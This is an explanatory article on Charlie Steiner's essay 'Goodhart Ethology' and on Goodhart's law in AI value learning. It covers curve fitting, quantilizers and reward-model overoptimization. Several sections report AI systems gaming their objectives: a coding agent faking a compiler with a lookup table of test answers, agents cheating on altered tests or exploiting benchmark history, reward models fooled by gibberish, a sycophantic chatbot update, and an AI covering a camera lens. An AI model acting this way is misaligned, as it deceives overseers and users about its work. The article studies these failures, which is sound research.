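# Charlie Steiner's "Goodhart Ethology": how Goodhart's law appears when an AI learns human values

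## What the post asks, and the ideas it relies on

"Goodhart Ethology" is an essay by Charlie Steiner about what goes wrong when an AI tries to learn what people want, published on 17 September 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the informal writing on AI safety. Its subject is Goodhart's law, which is that optimizing a measure that used to track what you want tends to break the link between the two. Steiner goes through the main ways of giving an AI a goal, from fitting a curve to people's ratings to building a model of the people themselves, and examines what fails in each and how. Ethology is the study of how animals behave in the wild, and the essay similarly looks at how Goodhart's law appears in different settings. Steiner also tries to describe each failure without comparing the result to a person's "True Values", Steiner's label for the single, complete and correct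 set of values that a person supposedly has, though Steiner thinks nobody has one.

"Goodhart Ethology" is the third of five posts in Steiner's sequence *Reducing Goodhart*. "Reducing" is a pun, since Steiner wants both to lessen the problem and to reduce it in the philosopher's sense, by explaining how the law arises from more basic facts about people and machines. The sequence grew out of an essay on AI designs that evade Goodhart's law. Steiner abandoned that essay after becoming convinced that its framing led to "complete nonsense". *Goodhart's Law*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, dates the introduction to 26 August 2021 and the fourth post to 2 November. It shows only ten comments on the introduction and four on "Goodhart Ethology".

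On 20 August 2022 Steiner announced "a very thorough edit-slash-rewrite" of the whole sequence. The posts kept their 2021 dates, and some comments quote sentences that are no longer in the text.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. He warned that a statistical pattern is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

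Steiner's example is a school system. People want students to get a general education, and scores on a short test of 100 questions correlate with how much a student knows. Somebody then changes the schools in whatever way raises the scores. The schools end up teaching only the answers to those 100 questions, and the students are worse educated than before. The test score is a proxy, a measure that people optimize in place of the thing they want.

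Steiner builds on a 2017 post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which distinguished four ways Goodhart's law can occur. Here, U is the proxy and V is the true goal.

- Regressional: U is V plus some noise, so picking the option with the highest U also picks out noise, and V turns out lower than U suggested.
- Extremal: situations in which U is very high may be quite unlike the ordinary situations in which people saw U and V go together.
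- Causal: U and V are correlated, but U does not bring V about, so pushing U up directly leaves V where it was.
- Adversarial: somebody with other goals learns that you are selecting on U and arranges for high U to coincide with what they want.

Garrabrant illustrates all four with height as a proxy for skill at basketball. A random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is shorter. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Taking up basketball doesn't make a person taller. People who hope to play professionally can lie about their height.

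Suppose U is V plus independent noise, and that V and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The expected value of V given U is then half of U, so an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. The option with the highest U is still the best choice, because a higher U means a higher expected V. Garrabrant therefore calls this regressional mechanism the most benign of the four, though also the hardest to avoid. The extremal mechanism can do serious damage, because V may fall as U rises past some point.

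Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. More important for Steiner's purpose, their formal definitions start from a goal, which is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, and a metric, which the decision-maker uses because the goal itself is unavailable. Each of the four mechanisms is a way for the metric to diverge from the goal, so none of them can be defined without the goal function.

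### Why Steiner thinks there is no V

In value learning, an AI uses data to infer what people want, so nobody has to write the goal down. Goodhart's law seems to mean that this will fail. Suppose a person's values are a function V that scores every possible state of the world, and the AI studies the person and arrives at a function U. Better data brings U closer to V, but the two will still differ somewhere. The AI then searches for the states with the highest U. A hard search favours states that U overrates, because they beat states that U rates correctly. The person gets a world that scores high on U but low on V. Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart because the AI is measured against one fixed standard.

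Steiner rejects the supposition at the start, arguing that humans do not have their values "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls" (Fortran is an early programming language). A person is a collection of atoms that does agent-like things only within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures. To infer a person's values, somebody has to decide which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. A longer list in the 2021 introduction survives because a commenter quoted it. According to that list, the inferred preferences depend on the state of the environment, which physical system one examines, how one draws inferences from it, how one settles conflicts, and how one extends the result to new situations. Steiner claimed that no way of making these choices is privileged and that different choices can give very different values.

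Steiner uses a reluctant heroin addict to show how this can happen even when every fact is known. One observer models the addict as wanting heroin, while another models the addict as not wanting it but suffering from a compulsion. The two observers can agree about everything the addict has ever said or done.

In denying V, Steiner denies only that people have a single utility function (a function giving each outcome a number) any deviation from which is bad. One reader objected that people obviously do value things, and asked how V related to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. The reply in the thread was that people have values in the ordinary sense, but no such function. The assumption that they do have one is common. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an academic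 critique, defining values as preferences, often under the name of "reward" or "utility", dominates both the theory and the practice of the field.

None of this makes a value-learning AI safe. If V does not exist, the pool can still be full of rubbish and the students can still know nothing, but "U missed V" no longer explains what went wrong. Steiner therefore needs another account of what counts as bad behaviour, and eventually proposes Relative Goodhart, which compares one model of a person's values with other reasonable models. In the comments on the fifth post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner credits the central ideas, including the idea that human preferences are under-defined, to Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher.

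### Two objections from the comments

One commenter on the introduction saw no great difficulty in preferences that change with circumstances. A person prefers apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos in the modern one, and perhaps simulated wafers that trigger bliss in some transhuman future. An AI can check which environment the person is in and serve the right food. If the AI also controls the environment, it can put the person in the one they prefer. This only requires the person to have coherent preferences within each environment and coherent preferences about environments. The commenter granted that it would be inconsistent if the person's favourite environment depended on where they already were, but thought this no worse than preferring oranges while holding an apple and apples while holding an orange, since any being with variable preferences needs some technique for such cases.

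Steiner answered that people are not coherent within a single environment either. The brain does not store a number for each state of the universe. When somebody offers a choice of Doritos or an apple and hears "apple", they update their model of the other person's preferences, and talk of preferences refers only to this kind of modelling. Sometimes the behaviour is irrational and fits no utility function. The commenter's scheme builds a large utility function out of smaller, local ones, so the AI must infer the smallest ones directly from the human. Unless people behave like rational maximizers at that level, the problem already arises there, and the scheme has no smaller functions to fall back on.

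This reply succeeds because the commenter had assumed the coherence that Steiner disputes. The commenter's fallback was a technique for settling inconsistencies, but Steiner says the data don't determine which technique to choose. Steiner did allow that trying to get better at inferring utility functions could be a legitimate response, provided one can say what "better" means.

Another commenter challenged Steiner more strongly, reading him as describing a family of models in which a human has beliefs and desires, with the desires as adjustable parameters. No setting of the parameters will predict a real human perfectly, but the commenter found this boring. The interesting claim would be that no setting comes close to good enough. The commenter argued that the items on Steiner's list (which system to examine, how to settle conflicts, and so on) show only that good parameters are hard to find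 or define, not that none exist.

Steiner replied that the post's target was the naive framing, in which humans have a utility function and one grades the AI against it. The big question, Steiner said, was how to talk formally about misalignment without such a unique standard. The commenter found this confusing, because Steiner seemed to call the framing wrong while arguing that it was too difficult to apply. Steiner thanked the commenter and agreed that the claim needed to be clearer.

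The rewritten introduction does better. In it, Steiner explicitly denies that people have True Values hidden inside them that are merely hard to get at, and writes that extracting values at all is a "theory-laden act of inference". The addict example shows why this matters. If two models explain all the evidence but disagree about what the addict wants, more evidence won't settle the disagreement, so the problem is not just that the values are hard to find. But the argument is conditional, as Steiner says openly in *Goodhart: Endgame*. The intuition that a person has one true set of values is no foundation to build on *if* the exact state of their brain allows different inferences about what they want. An opponent can reject this condition by picking a rule, such as "take the simplest model that predicts well", and calling its output V. V then exists, but only because someone chose the rule,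 and Steiner would ask why they chose that one.

The same commenter's second point is stronger. The commenter argues that Goodhart's law, as people apply it to AI risk, is an impossibility result, and that when proving something impossible, it helps to assume as much as you can in its favour. The existence of true values, V, is one such assumption. If value learning fails even when true values exist and the AI only has to find them, then dropping that assumption makes the problem worse, or at least different. Steiner does not address this in his reply in the thread.

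The commenter's argument is open to doubt. Assuming V makes the problem easier in one way but harder in another, because the target is then a single function and every departure from it is a failure. Without V, many different readings of what people want might each be acceptable, and *Goodhart: Endgame* aims only to end up inside a "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could ascribe to people. Even if V exists, "impossibility" is too strong a word. When the error is purely regressional, the top-scoring option is still the best choice, as the arithmetic above showed. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also treats the harm as conditional and discusses when maximizing a proxy utility function does damage. The commenter's argument does still show that denying V is not reassuring by itself. Somebody has to show that the blob is big enough for a powerful optimizer to land in, and the introduction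 contains no argument for that.

### Competent preferences

Steiner's second post starts from the question of how people easily recognize cases of Goodhart's law without knowing anyone's V. In its example, trainers who wanted a clean pool gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought in. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it up, delivering one scrap at a time. Anyone who hears the story immediately builds a small model of it, whose few variables are how much trash is in the pool, whether the dolphins are delivering any, and whether they get fish. In that model, the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish. People can use this model to conclude that the scheme backfired, without a complete theory of the trainers' values.

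Steiner calls a preference competent when modelling a person as having it is very useful for predicting them. For example, a person's preference for two bananas over one is competent if it reliably predicts their choices across a wide range of situations, especially ones they might really face. The preference is incompetent if their answer changes with the phrasing of the question or the order in which they read arguments for and against bananas, similar people disagree with them, and the preference does nothing to explain their other preferences. They may still be sincere when they say they prefer two bananas. Competent preferences can be small and local. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, which is not fundamental and holds only within a limited domain, but is useful there.

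As a possible measure, Steiner suggests scoring a whole model of a person:

competence = bits of predictive usefulness (over some timescale) − bits of model complexity

A model gains one bit of predictive usefulness when it doubles the probability it gives to what the person does. Suppose, for illustration, that writing "prefers two bananas" into a model takes ten bits. Without that clause, the model gives even odds whenever the person chooses between one banana and two. With it, the model gives two bananas a probability close to 1 and saves about one bit per choice. After ten choices the clause has saved about as many bits as it took to write, and after a hundred it is about ninety bits ahead. One might say that a person's most competent preferences are whatever preferences the highest-scoring model contains.

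The highest-scoring model might contain no preferences, because a good enough physical description of someone's brain and body would predict their behaviour without mentioning what they want. So Steiner requires the model to be agent-shaped, meaning that it must represent the person as having goals and acting on them. It should also give the person human limitations. Otherwise, an AI could conclude that people favour cancer because they fail to take the physically possible actions that would cure it. Steiner admits that the definition of "agent-shaped" is "somewhat magical", where "magic" is jargon for a step that ought to be possible but that nobody knows how to carry out. The timescale and the language used to measure complexity are also free choices. This makes the score a poor candidate for a hidden V, and Steiner does not offer it as one.

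A reader of the second post asked what it would mean to violate a preference of this kind. Steiner answered that it means the preference goes unsatisfied, as when a person wants two bananas and gets one. Steiner then raised a worry the reader might have had in mind, that if only prediction counts, an AI could infer that the person wants two bananas except when the AI gives them one. That inference would match the number of bananas perfectly, and no AI could ever do wrong. Steiner's response is that competence depends on how well and how efficiently the model predicts the person, not on how often the person gets their way. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that hypothesis helps explain how they have reacted to getting one.

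Competent preferences conflict, so an AI cannot simply check its plans for violations of them. A person may want bacon and also want to stay slim. Both desires help to predict what they do, and any future will frustrate some preference. Steiner therefore singles out the one-sided competent preference, which has no serious competent preference against it. The trainers' wish for a clean pool is one-sided because the hypothesis that they wanted a pool full of small scraps predicts their behavior far worse. These are roughly the cases in which what people "actually want" is obvious enough for Goodhart's law to apply smoothly. Steiner also anticipated a harder case, in which an AI has an incentive to produce things that humans cannot competently evaluate. By construction, nobody has a competent preference against such outputs, yet something still seems to have gone wrong. Steiner suspects that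 people then object to how the AI arrived at them.

Steiner planned to use these notions in "Goodhart Ethology" to describe each case in its own detail, setting aside the phrase "Goodhart's law" for a while and making no appeal to True Values. The essay opens by admitting that this only partly worked. Much of what people call Goodhart's law turned out to be humans who were "straightforwardly wrong" about what an AI would do once they switched it on. For example, programmers rewarded an AI for its score in a boat-racing game and got a boat that never finished the race. Failures this plain are hard to describe without sounding as if one were talking about objective values. Steiner also got to fewer of the unclear cases than intended. *Goodhart: Endgame* also concedes that assuming True Values handles the plain cases well, while it is hard to capture what is bad about some AIs that learn from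 human labels or human text with one-sided competent preferences.

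## Goals written down in advance: a fitted curve, two video games and quantilizers

### Curve fitting and the optimizer's curse

Steiner begins with the simplest case, a curve fitted to people's ratings. Suppose people have rated five courses of action, evenly spaced along some scale, and the ratings lie roughly on a straight line. A fourth-degree polynomial has five adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all five points. It therefore fits the random errors in the ratings as well as the trend, which statisticians call overfitting. One step past the last point, the polynomial's prediction is typically off by about 16 times the error in a single rating, while a straight line fitted to the same points is off by about the error in one rating. The usual remedy is to penalize complicated curves, which produces a simpler curve that fits the data less closely.

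Suppose an AI now uses the better curve to pick the action with the highest fitted rating. Steiner expects it to go wrong again because of the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, overestimated. Imagine 100 options that are all worth exactly 0, and estimates of them that each contain a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, although that option is worth 0 and none of the individual estimates was biased.

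A reader asked under the post why this counts as a failure. The reader argued that "mess up" normally means picking the wrong action, but with equal noise the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, as in Garrabrant's regressional case. Steiner agreed, but replied that the noise is unequal in curve fitting. Curves that fit the ratings tend to be similar near the data but can differ greatly farther away. If the AI weighs many such curves and corrects for the optimizer's curse, the correction keeps it near the data. The reader accepted this answer.

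A calculation shows that both were right. Suppose the true ratings have mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate is the true rating plus noise with standard deviation s. The best guess at the true rating behind an estimate x is then x/(1 + s²), so noisier estimates shrink more toward 0. Suppose also that one action is near the data and has an estimate of 2, while another is far from the data and has an estimate of 5.

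| Action | Estimate | Best guess, equal noise | Best guess, unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 2 | 1 (s = 1) | 1.6 (s = 0.5) |
| Far from the data | 5 | 2.5 (s = 1) | 0.5 (s = 3) |

With equal noise, both estimates are too high, but correcting them doesn't change their order, so the AI loses nothing by choosing the action estimated at 5. With unequal noise, the correction reverses the order. An AI that relies on the raw estimates then picks an action worth 0.5 on average when the other is worth 1.6. To avoid this, the AI has to know how noisy each estimate is, and a single fitted curve doesn't contain that information.

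Absolute Goodhart works very well here, as Steiner says, because the example assumes a true rating for every action. He objects that the example leaves out the interpretation needed to turn a messy physical situation into points on a curve.

### CoastRunners and Breakout

Programmers can also write a score themselves, or borrow one, instead of using ratings. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. When the AI company OpenAI trained an AI to maximize the score, it found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never finished the race. It still scored 20 percent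 higher on average than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling in CoastRunners to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps as well as the final result. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest. Designers can prevent this by rewarding each gain on some measure of progress and deducting the same amount for an equal loss, so that an agent that returns to its starting point has, roughly, earned nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat collected new points on every lap without losing any.

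Steiner thinks the programmers were wrong about what the AI would do. Asked beforehand what they wanted, they would have described a boat finishing the race very quickly. OpenAI's account supports this. The team assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so it added the game to an internal benchmark for racing games. Steiner can call the result a failure without appealing to True Values. A model in which the programmers wanted to win the race and made a mistake explains much more of their behaviour than one in which they wanted crashed boats, even though training an AI in a way that makes it crash a boat is some evidence for the second model. Winning is therefore a one-sided competent preference. Steiner warns that this explanation is finely tuned. If a preference had to hold in every context, the programmers' choice of reward would count against a preference for winning,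 and the theory would no longer match common sense.

In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the same method works. An AI trained to maximize the score learns clever tricks and becomes very good at the game. Its goal is still slightly off, because bricks farther back are worth more points and the AI tends to go for those first, even if people would rather finish the round sooner. Steiner says this does no harm because there is "simply no perverse solution available" within the game. Score and skilful play go together closely, even far above human level. The AI also has no way to act outside the game, barring bugs in the code, however long it trains, so it can't pursue a win in ways nobody would want, such as rearranging the universe.

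CoastRunners is a small game too, so a small domain doesn't by itself prevent perverse solutions. Video Pinball, an Atari game like Breakout, has a similar trick. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes how a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and keep nudging the table to score indefinitely. Carey calls this a clever solution but supposes, for the sake of the experiment, that the designer doesn't want it. The Breakout result therefore depends on the particular game as well as its size. Steiner's broader point is that perverse solutions are more likely in the real world, where an AI has far more room for them and people find it much harder to write down and check what they want.

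### Coding agents that game their tests

Software is a good place to check whether larger tasks leave more room for perverse solutions, because coding tasks vary enormously in size and programmers often write the score in advance as a set of automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times while revising its code. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. A second set, which the agents never saw, combined the same features as a real user would. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passed both sets. *SpecBench* measured gaming as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass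 rate on the hidden ones.

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

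In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can execute. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The specification described the program's purpose in plain language, but the search procedure around the agent chose between versions only by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the fake.

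These results only loosely fit Steiner's point about size. Program size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap (Zhao and colleagues report an R² of 0.21), and bigger programs are also harder to write. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest programmer of limited skill could produce the same gap, so the measure mixes gaming with incompetence. Adding visible tests that combined features helped in some cases but not in others. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

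*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by altering tests to contradict the specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved many files of real software, but on only 2.9% of small, self-contained problems. Steiner would predict more cheating in the larger domain, but the instructions also mattered. The small problems had perverse solutions too, and on another version of them GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report any flawed test. The domain was the same size in both conditions, and the model could have cheated in either. Steiner's account of Breakout doesn't cover this, because the Breakout AI pursues only its score, whereas a coding agent also responds to what people tell it.

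The newest measurements also show that a benchmark's size only partly explains how often agents exploit it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. The study counted a violation only when there was evidence that the agent knowingly exploited the evaluation, most often by finding the reference solution in the project's stored history. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% of passed tasks with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's, it was 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol and zero with GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark stayed the same, so its size can't explain these changes. The models may have changed their behaviour, but the study did not standardize the agents' access to the network or to the project history, so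 some of the change may come from the set-up.

Steiner thinks the biggest successes against Goodhart's law so far have come from restricting the search so that the AI can't reach a perverse solution. Coding benchmarks allow a direct test of this remedy. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved performance, but agents could still write code that treated the test cases specially. Luo and colleagues found that a repair could block the exact route an agent had used but leave another route to the same solution. After further repairs, none of the new attempts reached it. People had to find and block these routes one at a time, whereas in Breakout the game itself already limited the search.

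### Quantilizers

One can also leave the domain large and restrict how the AI chooses within it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that does this. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary circumstances, such as how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the written score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from what is left. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the single best-scoring action a person might conceivably take.

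Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution. "Cost" here means any harm that the written score leaves out. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, choosing from the top 10% can cost at most 10 times as much as the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The proof is short. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its cost, which is never negative. Then:

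expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

If a person would cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it at most once in ten thousand. A maximizer has no such limit, because it takes the disastrous action every time if that action has the highest score. The quantilizer's bound holds for every possible cost function, so nobody has to know which one is correct. This suits Steiner's purpose, because two observers who disagree about a person's values can each use their own cost function.

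The guarantee depends on the score leaving out only costs. Carey shows that if the missing part could be either enormously good or enormously bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee and only pure imitation does. A LessWrong post, *When to use quantilization*, argues that allowing for both is the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions have complex effects far into the future.

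Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks, including Video Pinball, by training them on the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. They did better than score-maximizing agents in all three, because the maximizers gamed the score every time. Choosing from the top 1% clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Video Pinball and a driving task. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball.

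To keep this guarantee, a quantilizer must give up most of its power to optimize. One bit of selection halves the set of options, so choosing from the top 1% amounts to log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. At that level the guarantee allows up to 100 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and each further bit doubles that limit. Repeated choices also raise the limit. If a quantilizer with q = 1% makes ten choices in a row, each choice can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 100, so the limit rises to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times the base distribution's expected harm, which is too high to offer any protection. The designer can instead have the quantilizer choose once among complete ten-step plans, which keeps the factor at 100 but leaves only 6.6 bits of selection for the whole plan. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

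Steiner concludes that quantilizers avoid adversarial examples, the options that a trained model scores highly although people would reject them, but are weak optimizers. This protection depends on such options being rare in the base distribution, because a quantilizer can still pick one by chance. By the same arithmetic, if one human plan in a trillion would solve some hard problem, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds such a plan at most once in ten billion attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model that imitates people. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world, and just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person makes both useful and harmful results more likely.

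## Goals learned from human labels and human text

People can often recognize what they want without being able to write down a rule. In that case they can label examples as good or bad, train a model to predict the labels, and have an AI look for whatever the model rates highest. Steiner describes three ways this can fail. The AI may find something people would reject on sight. It may get the good label without producing the good outcome the label stood for. Or it may produce something people can't competently judge.

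### Outputs that people would reject on sight

Steiner illustrates this failure with "Maximum Dog", an image altered to get the highest possible "dog" score from an image classifier. Nobody would pick it as the best example of a dog, so it is an adversarial example. Steiner can define "adversarial example" without appealing to True Values, because the definition refers only to the labels people gave and the label they would give now.

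Adversarial examples are hard to avoid because the model has to match human labels on inputs unlike its training data, and a search for the highest score leads to such inputs. Steiner suspects that a model usually fails on them because it hasn't learned the reasons behind the labels. People can then use those reasons to explain what is wrong with the output, so it hardly matters that their preferences are vague elsewhere.

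*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) supports this diagnosis for language models. Developers typically show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Some features nearly always occur together in this data. For instance, complete answers are rarely short because they usually need some elaboration. The data then provides little evidence about whether people liked the completeness or the length, and the reward model may learn to reward the wrong one.

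Reward models have their own version of Maximum Dog. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to find text that would score as highly as possible on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, while the gibberish that the search found averaged 43.8. All 800 gibberish samples beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings scored only about −3.4, so the search had found particular gibberish that the reward model overrates.

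### How far one can optimize a reward model

That was a deliberate attack, but ordinary training can also exploit a reward model's errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the language model apologized more and more until training collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with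 the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training makes highly scored answers more likely. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which captures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimized one gives it with probability P(x), then

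KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

For best-of-n sampling this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the benefit of optimizing and β the damage from overdoing it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization.

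They attribute the fall mainly to Garrabrant's extremal mechanism, because simple regressional error alone would not make the gold score fall. The experiment fits Absolute Goodhart well because the researchers supplied a V, the gold model. They acknowledge that the experiment can't detect any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

The language models in that study belonged to the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. But the true score does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the answer it scores highest does no harm. The paper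 also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, the true score may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing KL divergence during training. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping the training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the error exceeds t in a fraction 1/t² of the original model's answers. A new model could give such answers a fraction 1/t of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 1, with a KL divergence of roughly (log t)/t. This is 0.007 for t = 1,000 and 0.00001 for t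 = 1,000,000, so the penalty approaches zero as t grows. Almost all of the new model's answers would be the same as before, so on average they would be no better. With a light tail, where the fraction is e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 1 however large t is.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence prevents unlimited score inflation for some heavy tails where the KL penalty does not.

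The amount of human data also limits how much optimization is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks harm. The gain also grows slowly with more data. If the formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain log M fitted some of the data almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

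This gives developers a rule for how the limit should grow with their data, but not a way to find it without a gold model. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the limit in advance.

Developers can also repair the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained an AI to find answers that one reward model scored highly and another did not, such as text with no punctuation or with random words in the middle. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as examples of bad answers and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit the reward model. However, their search covered only the kind of text a language model normally writes, which excludes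 the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues later found in other reward models. Collecting fresh human feedback also helps, but each further round brings less improvement, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Winning the label

Steiner considers the second failure much worse. Suppose people rate a room through a camera, and the AI puts a nice picture over the lens. The AI has predicted the label correctly, because people who see the picture will approve. They would object if they knew about the room, but they never find out. Gao and colleagues mention a real case, in which a robotic hand trained with human feedback only *appeared* to grasp a ball.

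A more accurate model of the labels makes adversarial examples rarer, but it doesn't help here, because an AI that perfectly understood the labelling process would learn that good states of the world are whatever gets people to press the "like" button. Steiner asks how this differs from learning people's values, since in both cases the AI finds regularities in what people approve of and acts on them.

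Inferring values requires a model in which people are fallible agents with beliefs and desires. In the camera example, a model that only predicts button presses needs only the link between a tidy picture and a press. A model of the person explains the press by their desire for a tidy room and their belief that they are looking at one. Both models predict a press when the AI covers the lens, but only the second can represent the belief as false and the desire as unmet. The second model may be worse at predicting the button overall, because it has to explain people in terms of what they want, but it can distinguish a good outcome from one that people call good.

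A large-scale example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

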